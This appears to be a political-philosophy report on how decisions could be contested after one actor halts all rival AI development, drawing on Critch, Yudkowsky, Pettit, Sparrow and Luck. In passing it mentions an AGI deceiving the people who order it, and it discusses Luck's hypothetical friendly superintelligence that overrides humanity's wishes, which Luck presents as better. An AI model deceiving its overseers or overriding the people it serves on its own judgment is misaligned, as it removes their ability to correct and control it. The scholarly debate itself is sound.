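# How decisions could be contested after one actor has stopped all rival AI development

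## What it would mean for one actor to stop all rival AI development

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence means one that far outdoes them. Some researchers believe that a superintelligence its makers could not control would probably kill everyone, and that if many groups keep trying to build one, somebody eventually will. On this view, the danger ends only when one actor makes it impossible for the others to keep trying. A halting actor is a company, state, group of states or agency that has stopped all rival AI development and can keep it stopped, and the halt is that enforced stop.

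To maintain a halt on rival AI development, someone would have to keep deciding which computers are large enough to be dangerous, which research may go ahead, whom to inspect, how to punish cheating and when the emergency is over. Those decisions might continue for decades, and they would bind billions of people who had no part in making them. This report is about how those people could challenge a decision they thought wrong.

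### The case for a pivotal act, and the case against planning one

Writers on AI risk have a name for the step that ends the danger. A pivotal act, as Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, defines it, is one large act that suffices to turn humanity off a dangerous path and onto a safer one. Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI safety, does not want AI companies to plan such acts. He had heard the usual argument for them from dozens of people by the time he wrote Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), where he breaks it into three steps:

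1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the hardware of all the others, for example with drones that carry small electromagnetic charges.

Critch accepts steps 1 and 2 but rejects step 3. He argues that a company on its way to AGI will probably develop other startling capabilities first, and can show them to influential outsiders who had not thought them possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology, so the company would not have to do it alone, by force, at the last minute.

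Most of his objections concern the years before anyone acts. A team that means to shut down its rivals must hire people who can live with hostility towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with it. A recruit who questions the plan will look like a possible defector. If the team gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and people under that pressure act rashly. Rivals who hear of the plan from departing staff will race harder, and some will fear for their physical safety. The act itself is also risky because an AGI ordered to invade other people's property might be deceiving the people who gave the orders.

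Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet, but that AGI developers are the wrong people to plan for it. He would prefer to reach the same result through what he calls a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each put part of the change in place. His example is an "AI immune system", a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Different bodies would design the emitters and install them in different jurisdictions.

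Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this description hides how much force a halt would take. In a passage that Critch quotes, he argues that preventing every other AGI from being built takes great power, and that no mild measure would be enough. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he asked who would run the emitters, what they would do to a country that refused to let them monitor its computers, and whether anyone could be sure that this "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. These are good questions, and they also apply to whoever burns the GPUs. If several institutions carried out the halt instead of one, they would still hold that power between them.

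The disagreement is largely about whether others can be persuaded. One reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* wrote that people who favour a unilateral act mostly expect that they could never get the United Nations to care, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan.

### Three forms of halting actor

The simplest halting actor is one company or one state acting alone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" among experts that leads to such an actor. On this view, once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, each advance speeds up the next, and a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then applies the same systems to weapons, drone swarms and cyberattacks, until it can easily disable any opponent. It could use that advantage to stop every other AI programme, by threat or by war, and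 make its own position permanent. Some proponents hope for a milder outcome, in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead and then uses diplomacy to press the rest into a non-proliferation regime. The doctrine assumes that the leader can control its own superintelligence. People who doubt that expect extinction or permanent disempowerment, which would leave no halting actor whose decisions could be contested.

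Two great powers, such as the United States and China, could also act together, each policing its own companies and jointly forcing everyone else to stop. Neither would need a decisive lead over the other, but every other country would face both. Or many states could sign a treaty creating an agency to inspect, license and punish, as in a draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published. The agency would have whatever force its members provided.

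These actors would start out answerable to different people. A company answers to its owners and to any government that can still give it orders. At best, a state answers to its own citizens, and a council of two powers answers to the citizens of those two countries. Only a treaty agency would give most of the world's governments a seat, but a researcher or an ordinary citizen would usually have to go through one of those governments to contest a decision.

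No actor has stopped all rival AI development, and no government is close to doing so. Governments do take the danger more seriously than they did when Critch and Yudkowsky had their argument. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo 2026) reports a bill with the same aim in Britain. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only a president can declare one, as *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino 2026) points out, though Sanders will have a Senate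 majority behind him when he tries again in January. Even if Congress passed the bill, the United States would have stopped only its own developers until other countries signed agreements.

So far, Washington and Beijing have only talked. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Within days the two governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After a further meeting in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But the two countries were still competing for supremacy in the technology (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,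 Bessent says*, 2026), and neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). These agreements fall far short of a joint council that could order a third country to switch off its data centres.

Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that fears about AI hackers and very capable AI agents are pushing lawmakers to act. This gives Critch a little support, since it is roughly the mechanism he predicted. Yudkowsky's view also has some support, because none of this has yet amounted to a halt.

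### Whether the halt was right, and who may challenge what follows

The rest of this report concerns who may challenge the decisions an actor makes after stopping all rival AI development, and before whom. Whether the halt was justified is a separate question, which depends on how likely extinction was, what else might have prevented it and how much harm the halt did. People may dispute later decisions whatever the answer. Someone who believes the halt saved the world may still think the actor closed the wrong laboratory last month, and someone who considers the halt a crime will still need somewhere to take a complaint.

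Critch mostly objected to planning a halt, but his remarks about hiring also apply to what happens after one. An organisation that had spent years recruiting people who could tolerate hostility to the outside world, and had learned to treat doubters as defectors, would handle complaints badly. A treaty agency with staff from many countries might do better, though that is an untested guess about how institutions form habits.

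### Why a kind master is still a master

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, has a theory of freedom that fits the question closely. He argues that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them, contrary to a common liberal view. A slave whose owner happens to be kind or lazy may suffer no interference and is still a slave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the core of his definition, which is that to dominate others is to have discretionary power to interfere with their choices, whether or not one ever uses it. People escape domination only if they would be safe even if the powerful turned against them.

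Such power is dominating because the people under it do not control it. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, illustrates Pettit's point with a horse whose rider lets it wander. The horse still wears a bridle, and it goes where it likes only because the rider does not mind. Luck cites one account on which power over someone is arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules or procedures reliably give that person control over its use. An actor that had stopped all rival AI development and then approved every application would therefore still dominate the applicants if it could have refused any of them at will and they could have done nothing about it.

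The definition of domination may not cover a council of great powers, because in Pettit's view only agents can dominate, and a crowd is not automatically an agent. A class of students could in principle band together and drive out their professor, but the professor need not take that possibility seriously while they have no organisation and no reason to expect one another to join in. Christian List and Pettit hold that a group can dominate when it is a group agent, meaning that it can form judgments and act on them as one. A company, a state and a treaty agency all qualify, but two rival governments may not. The encyclopedia also describes a "latent team", a group whose members have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. Two powers with a standing arrangement to enforce a halt would be at least a latent team, so a small country could not safely assume that they would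 fall out.

### Sparrow's argument and Luck's reply

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow turned this theory against a popular hope about superintelligence, that all would be well if only its makers could make it friendly. Luck sets out the argument in three premises:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If people should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If people should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

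The conclusion is that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Premise 1 is the least controversial, and Pettit strengthens it by arguing that justice and democracy also depend on freedom. Premise 2 follows from his definition of freedom as the absence of domination.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Sparrow defends it by arguing that a friendly machine could still dominate people, as a benevolent dictator does, because domination depends on what the machine could do rather than what it would want. The machine might consult people before it acted, but Sparrow thinks the final check on any ruler is the people's ability to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Its makers might try to make it incapable of hostile wishes, but Sparrow doubts that they could, and doubts that something so constrained would be a real agent. He also applies Pettit's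 "eyeball test", on which free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, which humans could not do with a superintelligence.

Luck tests premise 3 by putting God in the machine's place. Many philosophers conceive of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and Luck finds that Sparrow's reasons apply to him too. God's goodness would not give anyone control over him, and nobody could remove him from power. So a person who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to give up a premise. Luck finds no relevant difference between God and the machine that would help a believer at premise 3, so he gives up premise 1.

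Luck argues from two imagined futures. In both, humanity becomes decadent with the help of a friendly superintelligence and decides to destroy any alien civilisation that might one day threaten its comforts. In one future, the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humanity carries out the plan. In the other, it can, and it stops humanity. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although the superintelligence dominates humanity in it. He concludes that people should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could dominate them for the right reasons. He compares this to parenting. On Anca Gheaus's account, parents need some unchecked power over their children to care for them properly, but they should choose the least dominating arrangement that works. Luck grants that adults are not children, and he is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be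 the right sort of master.

This is a fair reply to Sparrow's blanket conclusion, but it gives little reassurance about an actor that stops all rival AI development. Luck's good dominator interferes only when interference is right, and can tell when that is. No company or ministry fits that description, because officials make mistakes, protect their own positions and favour their own country or shareholders, and they may sincerely believe that all of this serves humanity.

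A human institution is also easier to live under than Sparrow's machine because people can sometimes check it. Sparrow thought a superintelligence would outwit every attempt to do so. An institution's staff can refuse orders or leak documents, judges can summon its directors, and voters can sometimes replace the ministers in charge. Because it consists of people, rules and procedures can give outsiders some control over it, including the power to challenge its decisions, which Pettit calls editorial control. How much control they have depends on how much the institution still needs other people. A halting actor with an obedient superintelligence for its police and army would need very few, and everybody else would be close to the position Sparrow describes. If somebody must have the power to keep AI development stopped, it is sensible to borrow Gheaus's standard for parents and prefer the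 arrangement that dominates people least.

### Three complaints

In the first of three imagined cases, a team of medical researchers wants to train a model to help doctors diagnose rare cancers. Training it would take more computing power than the halting actor allows, and the actor refuses permission. The researchers say their model could not do anything dangerous. The dispute is narrow and technical, and an expert could probably settle it. Some patients may die because of each month of delay.

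In the second complaint, a state objects that the halting actor has seized one of its data centres on suspicion that engineers there were secretly training a forbidden system. The state denies this and wants the data centre back. Much of the evidence is likely to be intelligence that the halting actor will not show to anyone, especially the state it accuses. If the suspicion is correct, returning the data centre even for the length of a hearing could be disastrous.

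In the third case, a large part of the public argues that the reasons for the halt have lapsed because researchers have learned to control advanced AI, and that the halt now mainly serves those who enforce it. None of these people has lost a permit or a building. They object to the decision to keep the halt in force, which the halting actor makes again every year the halt continues, however good its original reasons were. This may be the hardest complaint to bring before the halting actor, because the actor would have to give up its own power to accept it.

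## The people as author and the people as editor

Most of the people behind these complaints could never vote the halting actor out of office, so if elections were the only means of controlling power, they would have no control over that actor. Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, argues that people also share in controlling a decision when they can challenge it with some chance of winning, even if they had no part in making it.

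Pettit's argument depends on his view of democracy as a way of making governments act on public reasons, which are the considerations that everyone in a community accepts as relevant to its common decisions. On the more familiar view, democracy lets a people impose its will, much as an independent adult runs his or her own life, so the referendum would be the ideal instrument and elections the next best. People discover public reasons by arguing. Someone who wants a new airport has to offer grounds that the neighbours will at least listen to, and over many such arguments everyone comes to accept certain grounds and to expect everyone else to accept them. People may still disagree about how much each ground weighs. If they cannot agree on the airport, they can often agree on a fair way to decide, such as a vote among representatives, an impartial umpire or even a lottery.

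In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) says that two kinds of reason pass this filter. Some are neutral, such as the prosperity of the whole society or the best route to an agreed goal. Others are complaints from one group that the rest accept as reasonable, for example that a measure would make life hard for people in rural areas. The mere fact that a policy would benefit one's own group does not pass, and neither does an appeal to an ideal that others do not share. The medical researchers in the first complaint could therefore point to the patients who will die, but not to the prizes they hope to win.

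### Two kinds of mistake

A government that intends to follow public reasons can still miss a policy that those reasons support, which Pettit calls a false negative. It can also adopt a false positive, a policy that serves only a faction though its supporters present it as good for everyone.

Elections mainly reduce false negatives. Candidates who compete for votes have a reason to seek policies that people would welcome, and the prospect of the next election keeps the winners to their promises. Elections are a weak safeguard against false positives and can even produce them. A majority may vote for its own interest at everyone else's expense, or insiders with office, money or connections may influence a policy out of voters' sight. Pettit therefore wants a separate safeguard that lets anyone who believes a decision serves a faction challenge it, "arguing with some prospect of success" that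 public reasons do not support it and that the government should change or drop it.

He explains the two safeguards by comparing them to publishing. Through elections, the people act together as the author of the laws. Through contestation, they act individually or in groups as editors, who review the laws and strike out what nobody can justify. The theory appeals to those subject to a halting actor mainly because each person holds this editorial control, so using it does not require a majority. A small country or a laboratory with twelve staff could never outvote the rest of the world, but it could act as an editor if it had a good argument and someone who had to listen to it.

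The idea is much older than the comparison. In the Roman republic the consuls ran the government, and the senate and the tribunes could obstruct them. Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, adds that a citizen could appeal against an official's action to any of ten tribunes, whose job resembled that of an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies. A citizen could also demand a court hearing on a magistrate's proposed punishment, and up to a hundred fellow citizens would decide the case by vote. Only fairly wealthy men could become magistrates, but a poor Roman could sometimes stop a magistrate who went too far.

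### How an editor controls a newspaper

Newspaper editors control what their writers produce even when they do not change a word. Pettit distinguishes three forms of control. Interventional control is when the editor rejects an article, rewrites it or sends it back. Inhibitory control is when a writer leaves out a paragraph, expecting the editor to object. Virtual control is when the editor likes an article and prints it unchanged. The editor could have stopped it, and so shares responsibility for it with the writer.

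Citizens can have the same three forms of control over a government. They may get a court to strike down a law, officials may soften the law because they fear protest, or people may let the law pass because they are content with it, although they could have fought it. Only the first, intervention, actually causes anything, as Pettit concedes in a footnote to *Depoliticizing Democracy*. The other two depend on the fact that the government would have acted differently if people had thought differently.

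Virtual and inhibitory control could let people control a halting actor without constantly going to court, but such control is hard to see. Suppose that a halting actor decides ten thousand permit applications in a year and nobody appeals. The applicants may be satisfied, or officials may be avoiding decisions that would provoke a challenge. The applicants may also have concluded that appeals are hopeless, in which case they have no control. An outsider would see no appeals in any of these cases. Telling them apart requires asking what would happen if somebody did appeal, because both kinds of control depend on the prospect of intervention. The best evidence is that past appeals have forced the halting actor to change its decisions.

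### Challenging decisions and forestalling them

Contestation is reactive when people object to something a government has done or is about to do. The formal channels are courts, tribunals, human rights commissions and ombudsmen. Public opinion is an informal channel, provided the news media are independent and compete. Pettit cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who argued that the Victorian state came to regulate factories and emigrant ships after people publicised abuses and the public was outraged. MacDonagh thought governments acted because they feared seeming indifferent, and he gave little credit to the election of reformers. Opposition parties and campaign groups also contest decisions on other people's behalf, and Pettit suspects that campaign groups matter more here than elected politicians.

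Editors also issue guidelines to their writers, because correcting every article by hand would leave little time for anything else. Pettit calls the political equivalent proactive contestation, and it takes three forms. Constitutional limits forbid in advance what people would certainly contest. Arm's-length bodies, such as central banks and electoral commissions, make the decisions that politicians would be tempted to make badly. Consultation lets people object to a proposal while the government can still easily change it.

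Pettit would move more decisions, including those on criminal sentencing, to arm's-length bodies than most countries do. In the 1988 US presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a crime that the prisoner Willie Horton committed while on temporary release. Massachusetts punished crime more lightly than most states, and its crime figures compared favourably with theirs, but this one horrifying case arguably put Dukakis on the defensive. Pettit would give sentencing to a commission that weighs overall costs and benefits, and leave parliament with ultimate control.

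An actor that had stopped its rivals would face similar temptations. If its inspectors discovered one hidden training run, public anger might push it to ban research unrelated to the danger. Its officials would also have a conflict of interest in deciding whether the emergency was over, like politicians drawing their own constituency boundaries, because they could lose their jobs if they said it was. By Pettit's principle that nobody should judge their own cause, people with nothing to lose either way should make that decision.

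Routine matters are easier. A halting actor could consult hospitals before setting exact limits on computing power, and publish those limits with the grounds for exemption. The medical researchers might then never need to complain. Pettit admits that organised lobbies often dominate consultations. As a remedy, he suggests the deliberative opinion poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which perhaps three hundred randomly chosen people study and discuss a question before giving their opinions.

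### Three preconditions

People can contest a decision by argument, as opposed to force, only if three things are already in place:

1. There must be a stock of public reasons. A community normally builds one up through a long habit of public debate.
2. People must be able to see what the government is doing and how it claims to justify it. A rule that officials must put their reasons on record would help.
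3. People in all parts of society must trust the forums. They need to believe that a challenge will succeed if it deserves to and fail if it does not.

On trust, Pettit cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleagues, who found that people tend to accept a ruling, even one they dislike, if they think the process was impartial. Street protest needs a different kind of trust, that officials will resign or back down once everyone knows they acted on bad grounds.

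Pettit also assumes that the decision-maker acts for reasons. He uses this point against government by referendum, because majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another, and nobody can argue with an authority that is "as capricious as the wind and the weather". A council of two great powers could have the same fault. If the United States let China keep one laboratory open in exchange for closing another in a third country, the closure would rest only on a bargain, and the third country would have no argument to rebut.

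### Pettit's case for unelected international bodies

Pettit applies the theory to international organisations, though he warns that he is no expert on them. Critics call these organisations a new oligarchy because unelected commissioners, diplomats and judges now have great power over people's lives. Pettit agrees that this complaint would be very serious if democracy consisted only of elections. Governments may be free to leave the organisations they join, but the penalties are often so large that leaving is no longer a practical choice. A government that signs up can therefore look as though it has sold its people into slavery. Pettit thinks the situation is much better if democracy also has an editorial side, and he defends three claims.

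Pettit argues first that international bodies need elections less than national governments do. Elections encourage politicians to search for good policies, hold them to their programmes and stop a clique from taking over. They also produce a government that others can contest. In international bodies, Pettit expects national governments to search for good policies, because they join in the hope of gaining something and have every reason to look for more. Officials serve limited terms, which makes a permanent clique unlikely. They don't face election, but people can hold them to their duties by contesting what they do.

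Pettit also thinks that international bodies can meet the preconditions for contestation, occasionally better than national governments can. The states that found an organisation write its brief, which settles in advance which considerations count, and they can insist on openness and impartial hearings. Because they are far fewer than the citizens of a country and have much more bargaining power, they should find it easier to get what they ask for. Once the organisation is running, they have a motive to champion their citizens, at least where parliament and the press would punish them for failing to. Campaign groups can also join forces across borders. Pettit adds a point from the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, that a regulator that oversees firms in many countries is harder for any one firm to capture.

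Finally, Pettit argues that international bodies can improve democracy within countries. Until the mid-1990s Tasmania kept laws that discriminated against gay people, apparently with majority support. Australia's federal government had signed a United Nations convention that prohibited such discrimination, and it used its treaty powers to overrule the state. This took some authorial control from Tasmania's voters and gave some editorial control to a minority that had been losing every argument at home. Pettit sees the same pattern in the European Court of Human Rights. He quotes the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who thinks the European system works mainly by shaming and co-opting people inside each country, and only where public opinion is free and judges are independent.

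These claims describe organisations that many states set up together. Pettit says in a proviso to the second claim that the preconditions can hold for any international institution that is "not dominated by a particular country or group of countries". He says little more about this condition, but his reasons for optimism all depend on it. Governments can write a fair brief and insist on open decisions only if the body needs their agreement, and a state that can go ahead without the others writes the brief alone.

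A single state as halting actor would violate the proviso almost by definition, and a two-power council would clearly be a dominating group of countries. The proviso does not mention companies, but Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, wants no people to live under the domination of another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation, a list that includes every form of halting actor. Even a treaty agency would satisfy the proviso only if no small group of members could run it as they pleased, but a few members would probably supply most of its inspectors, intelligence and means of force.

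### Testing the preconditions on a halting actor

Every halting actor would start with one public reason, preventing human extinction, which almost everyone accepts as relevant. That reason alone does little to help a challenger. If any small reduction in the risk of extinction justified any refusal, the medical researchers could not win. They need other reasons that count beside it, such as the lives of their patients, equal treatment for similar applicants, or a rule that a restriction must reduce the danger by enough to justify the harm it does. Governments negotiating a treaty would probably insist on several of these. Two powers would write down the reasons that mattered to them. A state acting alone would rely mostly on its own national debate, where harm to foreigners tends to count for little. A company's duty to its shareholders is not a reason for anyone else.

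Liggett (2013) argues that Pettit's account of contestation rests on an unsteady notion of the public's interests and ideas. If that notion is unsteady within one country, it must be more so among eight billion people who have never held a common debate. Pettit (2019) offers the beginning of an answer in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*. People who argue with others instead of fighting them have to use considerations the others will recognise, so arguing itself produces shared standards. The standards may be vague, but they still rule out many policies, and they can sharpen over time, as Americans' idea of equality did when they gave up the doctrine of "separate but equal". A halting actor that wanted to meet this precondition would therefore have to encourage argument about its decisions long before it had a settled list of relevant reasons.

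Every form of halting actor would have an excuse for secrecy, because an exact account of why a training method is dangerous might teach people to use it, and some evidence would come from spies. A company could also call almost anything a trade secret. A democratic state would have a legislature, a press and courts that could force some of its reasons into the open, though perhaps only for its own citizens. In a two-power council, each power would have a motive to publicise the other's abuses, except when an abuse suited both. The Romans similarly gave each office to several men, and citizens could sometimes get one of them to act against another. A treaty could require its agency to give written reasons for every refusal, and members outside the inner circle would want that requirement.

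Trust in the forums may be the hardest condition to meet. A company could set up an appeals board, but it would choose the members and could dissolve it. A state's own courts might satisfy its own citizens, but Pettit asks that all the groups concerned have confidence in the forums, and a Chinese laboratory would hardly trust an American court to judge the American government fairly. Judges from both countries might settle disputes between the two, but if both had agreed to seize a third country's data centre, that country would face only judges from its accusers. A treaty agency has the best chance of earning this trust, since it could appoint judges from many countries, including some with no AI industry to protect.

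Pettit's argument fits a treaty agency best, a state acting alone or a two-power council badly, and a company hardly at all. Even for a treaty agency, the argument has a timing problem, because it relies on the bargaining power of the founding governments. Before signing, a government can withhold its signature, its chips or its territory until it gets a fair appeals procedure. Once the halt is in force, it can no longer threaten to leave, because the agency exists to stop states from resuming AI development on their own. Governments that want a right to challenge the agency's decisions would have to write it into the treaty at the start and protect it afterwards.

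### Editing what one did not write

A treaty agency would also give most people an indirect share in authorship, since their governments would have negotiated its powers. This share is worth little to people whose governments do not represent them. If a company or a single state imposed the halt, everyone outside it would have no role as an author and could at most be an editor.

Editors in that position could still get a laboratory reopened or a wrongly seized building returned, but they can only respond to decisions that somebody has made. Suppose it would be wise for the halting actor to compensate countries that had lost an industry, or to build a supervised facility where outsiders could train large medical models. If nobody inside the organisation proposes it, the editors have nothing to challenge. Such an omission is a false negative, and Pettit himself relies on elections to prevent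 false negatives.

He has a partial answer, because he never expected authors and editors to have entirely separate roles. Newspaper editors often negotiate changes with their writers until they are almost co-authors. Similarly, a tribunal that kept hearing the same complaint might suggest new rules, and MacDonagh's Victorians obtained new laws by protesting. But Victorian governments had reason to worry about public anger, and an actor that had halted its rivals, with overwhelming force and no elections, would have much less reason to.

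Whether editors could end the halt itself depends partly on whether the halting actor gives it an expiry date. If the halt continues until somebody decides to stop it, the public in the third complaint is asking for a new decision, which only an author can make. If the halt lapses unless the halting actor renews it each year and gives reasons, the public can act as an editor and contest the renewal like any other decision.

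Pettit's comparison also makes contestation sound more powerful than it is. A newspaper editor can refuse to print an article, but a citizen can only, in Pettit's phrase, "trigger an impartial, effective adjudication", which a judge or commissioner then decides. The citizen is more like a reader who writes in to complain. The outcome then depends heavily on who the judges are, and some of Pettit's critics think they will usually be the wrong people.

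### Whether unelected review is democratic

The critics fear that contestation gives more power to people who already have plenty. White (2014) treats oligarchy as a permanent risk in capitalist societies and wants robust institutions to counter it. He discusses Pettit alongside John McCormick, a political theorist who would revive offices like the Roman tribunate for ordinary citizens. Dzoba, in *Guarding Against Imperium*, finds that Pettit's institutions don't match his theory of freedom and leave a power gap between legislators and ordinary citizens.

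A stronger form of the objection is that Pettit worries insiders will bend policy to suit themselves, yet proposes to stop them with judges, commissioners, auditors and professional campaigners, who are mostly insiders too. People with money for lawyers will bring most of the cases. Under a halt, a chip manufacturer could litigate for years, but a village that wanted a better diagnostic tool for its clinic could not afford a hearing. Very few people would understand advanced AI well enough to judge a technical dispute, and most of them would have worked either for the halting actor or for a laboratory it had closed.

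Pettit answers the charge that review is undemocratic with an older understanding of democracy, on which a system is democratic if ordinary people can control those who govern, by whatever means. The Greeks thought of Athens as the model democracy because ordinary people had power there, although it filled most offices by lottery and held hardly any elections. Populists who answer every court or commission with "Who elected them?" assume that an election reveals a single will of the people. Pettit calls this a myth, since different voting rules or district boundaries would have revealed a different will from the same voters. Pettit (2024) argues in *Democracy*, a handout for a lecture in Australia, that electing the reviewers would give them motives that conflict with their job.

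The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that only elections can make power democratic, but it is less successful against White's worry about oligarchy. The Athenians used the lottery to put ordinary people into office, which a panel of experts does not do. That may not matter for the narrow dispute over the cancer model, because the parties mainly need someone who knows the subject. But on whether humanity should go on living under a halt, an engineer's opinion is worth no more than a nurse's once both know the risks. Pettit's handout lists citizens' assemblies among the bodies that can contest decisions on the public's behalf, and a randomly chosen assembly with expert advisers would answer much of White's objection on questions like this one.

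Two older objections to review come from Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, who thought it weakens government. Bodin, a French jurist, published his theory of sovereignty in 1576, four years after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of French Protestants, when he feared civil war. He argued that laws are commands and that commands need a single commander, so nobody else in the state can check that commander. Hobbes compared a divided state to a man with other men growing out of his sides. An actor that has halted rival AI development could easily borrow this argument and insist that the halt will fail unless one body has the last word.

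Pettit agrees that a state needs a final authority, but he thinks it can be the whole system instead of one part. He cites the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor who tours the Oxford colleges and then asks to see the university, not realising that the colleges make it up. In the same way, courts, legislature and executive can together make up the sovereign, if they work under rules that produce a coherent set of laws. An enforcement agency and a review tribunal could also share final authority under one treaty. His argument would not apply to a company that had created its own tribunal and could abolish it, because the company would still hold final authority.

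The efficiency objection is that many checks produce deadlock. Pettit grants that the United States suffers from polarised voters, private lobbying and gridlock. He tentatively blames the extreme degree to which it disperses power, and contrasts it with Australia, where the prime minister needs the continuing support of the legislators and can usually get a programme through. Australia still has independent courts, an ombudsman, an audit office and an anti-corruption commission. His explanation rests on a comparison of only two countries. For an actor that has halted rival AI development, the practical lesson would be to let one body act quickly and another review what it did, without giving a dozen bodies a veto. Neither country has had to decide whether to return a data centre that might be used to end the world, so the comparison cannot show how much review a halt could withstand.

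### From author and editor to equal control

In 2002 Pettit was mainly interested in whether people could challenge decisions. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he sets a higher standard, arguing that state coercion does not dominate people if they share control over it equally. John Danaher, summarising Pettit's theory for IEET, a technology ethics institute, explains why control is more than influence. A man who stands in the road waving his arms influences the traffic, since drivers will at least swerve, but a police officer making the same gestures controls it, because drivers recognise the signals and obey them. A halting actor that read every complaint with interest and sometimes changed its mind would be giving people only influence.

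*The Control Theory of Legitimacy* contains the hardest test for a well-meaning actor that has halted its rivals. Pettit imagines a small committee that governs a country and always decides on grounds that everyone accepts as relevant. He says that the committee still dominates the people under it, as a kind slave owner does, because nothing forces it to decide this way. The domination ends only when people outside the committee can make it hard for the committee to decide any other way, and when everybody has equal access to the means of doing so. For this he proposes elections, auditors, courts, protest and a constitution that nobody can quickly amend.

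Equal access also sets a higher standard for the international bodies that Pettit defended in 2002. He relied then on national governments to speak for their citizens, but a complaint backed by a great power is more likely to succeed than the same complaint backed by a poor country or by no government. A treaty agency could meet the earlier standard with an open procedure and honest judges, but equal access would also require that a researcher's chance of a fair hearing not depend on nationality.

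By 2024 the author and the editor had faded from Pettit's account. He now calls a good democracy polycentric, with many centres of power and three kinds of channel for controlling them. Disciplinary controls bind officials from within, through constraints such as the rule of law and the duty to give reasons. Contestatory controls let citizens and their proxies challenge decisions. Selectional controls settle who gets which office, by election or by transparent appointment. In the handout, Pettit warns against "privileging" elections but still gives them an important role. They may not pick the best rulers, but they force rivals for power to practise free speech, free association and access to information, all of which contestation depends on. An actor that had stopped rival AI development and held no elections would need some other way to keep those freedoms in daily use.

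Pettit has also argued that people need control over the constitution itself, which the editor's role did not include, as well as over what officials do under it. He suggests referendums that citizens can start and that lobbies cannot hijack. Applied to a halting actor, this would give people the power to rewrite its charter, which goes well beyond a right to appeal against its rulings. Pettit's later theory therefore gives less support to a halting actor that offers only contestation than a reader of the 2002 paper might expect.

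The halting actor's origin raises a further difficulty. Pettit thinks that nobody can complain merely of living under a state, because history has divided the world into states and no one can undo that. A state also does not dominate people by continuing to exist, since others would take over its territory if it gave up. The appeal to history would not work for a halting actor, because somebody would have chosen to create it, perhaps within living memory. The halting actor could still argue, as a state can, that it dares not step down, because someone else would then build a superintelligence. That defence holds only while the danger lasts. The public in the third complaint denies that the danger still exists, so a forum that could not hear their case would have to take the halting actor's defence on trust.

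Pettit proposes what he calls the tough-luck test for judging whether citizens have enough control over the state. Every state makes decisions that hurt somebody, such as a planning decision that lowers the value of a house. If citizens share equally in controlling the state, the owner can regard the loss as bad luck, like storm damage, and has no ground for resentment. The medical researchers might come to see the refusal of their application that way if the computing limit was public, other applicants faced the same limit and an impartial forum had heard their appeal. The state that lost its data centre could see its loss that way only if the halting powers' own data centres ran the same risk of seizure.

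Pettit uses this test to decide how citizens may oppose a state. If the state is legitimate, people who object to its laws should contest them within the system, through courts, elections, protest or civil disobedience, rather than try to overthrow it. If it is illegitimate, they may seek to replace it, unless trying would do too much harm. Under a halt, trying to replace the actor that imposed it could lead to extinction. People might therefore have good reason to leave that actor in place even though it dominated them, but their restraint would not make it legitimate.

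## Appeal bodies and the example of the UN sanctions lists

An actor that has halted rival AI development could easily set up an address for complaints and promise to read every message, but then send polite replies without changing its decisions. How much more an appeal offers depends on six features of the forum that hears it.

Reviewers need independence, which depends on how they are appointed and how they can be removed. A reviewer whose contract comes up for renewal every year has a reason not to annoy whoever renews it, even if the appointment was fair. Reviewers also need access to the evidence. If all they see is a one-page summary calling the cancer model dangerous, they can do little except agree.

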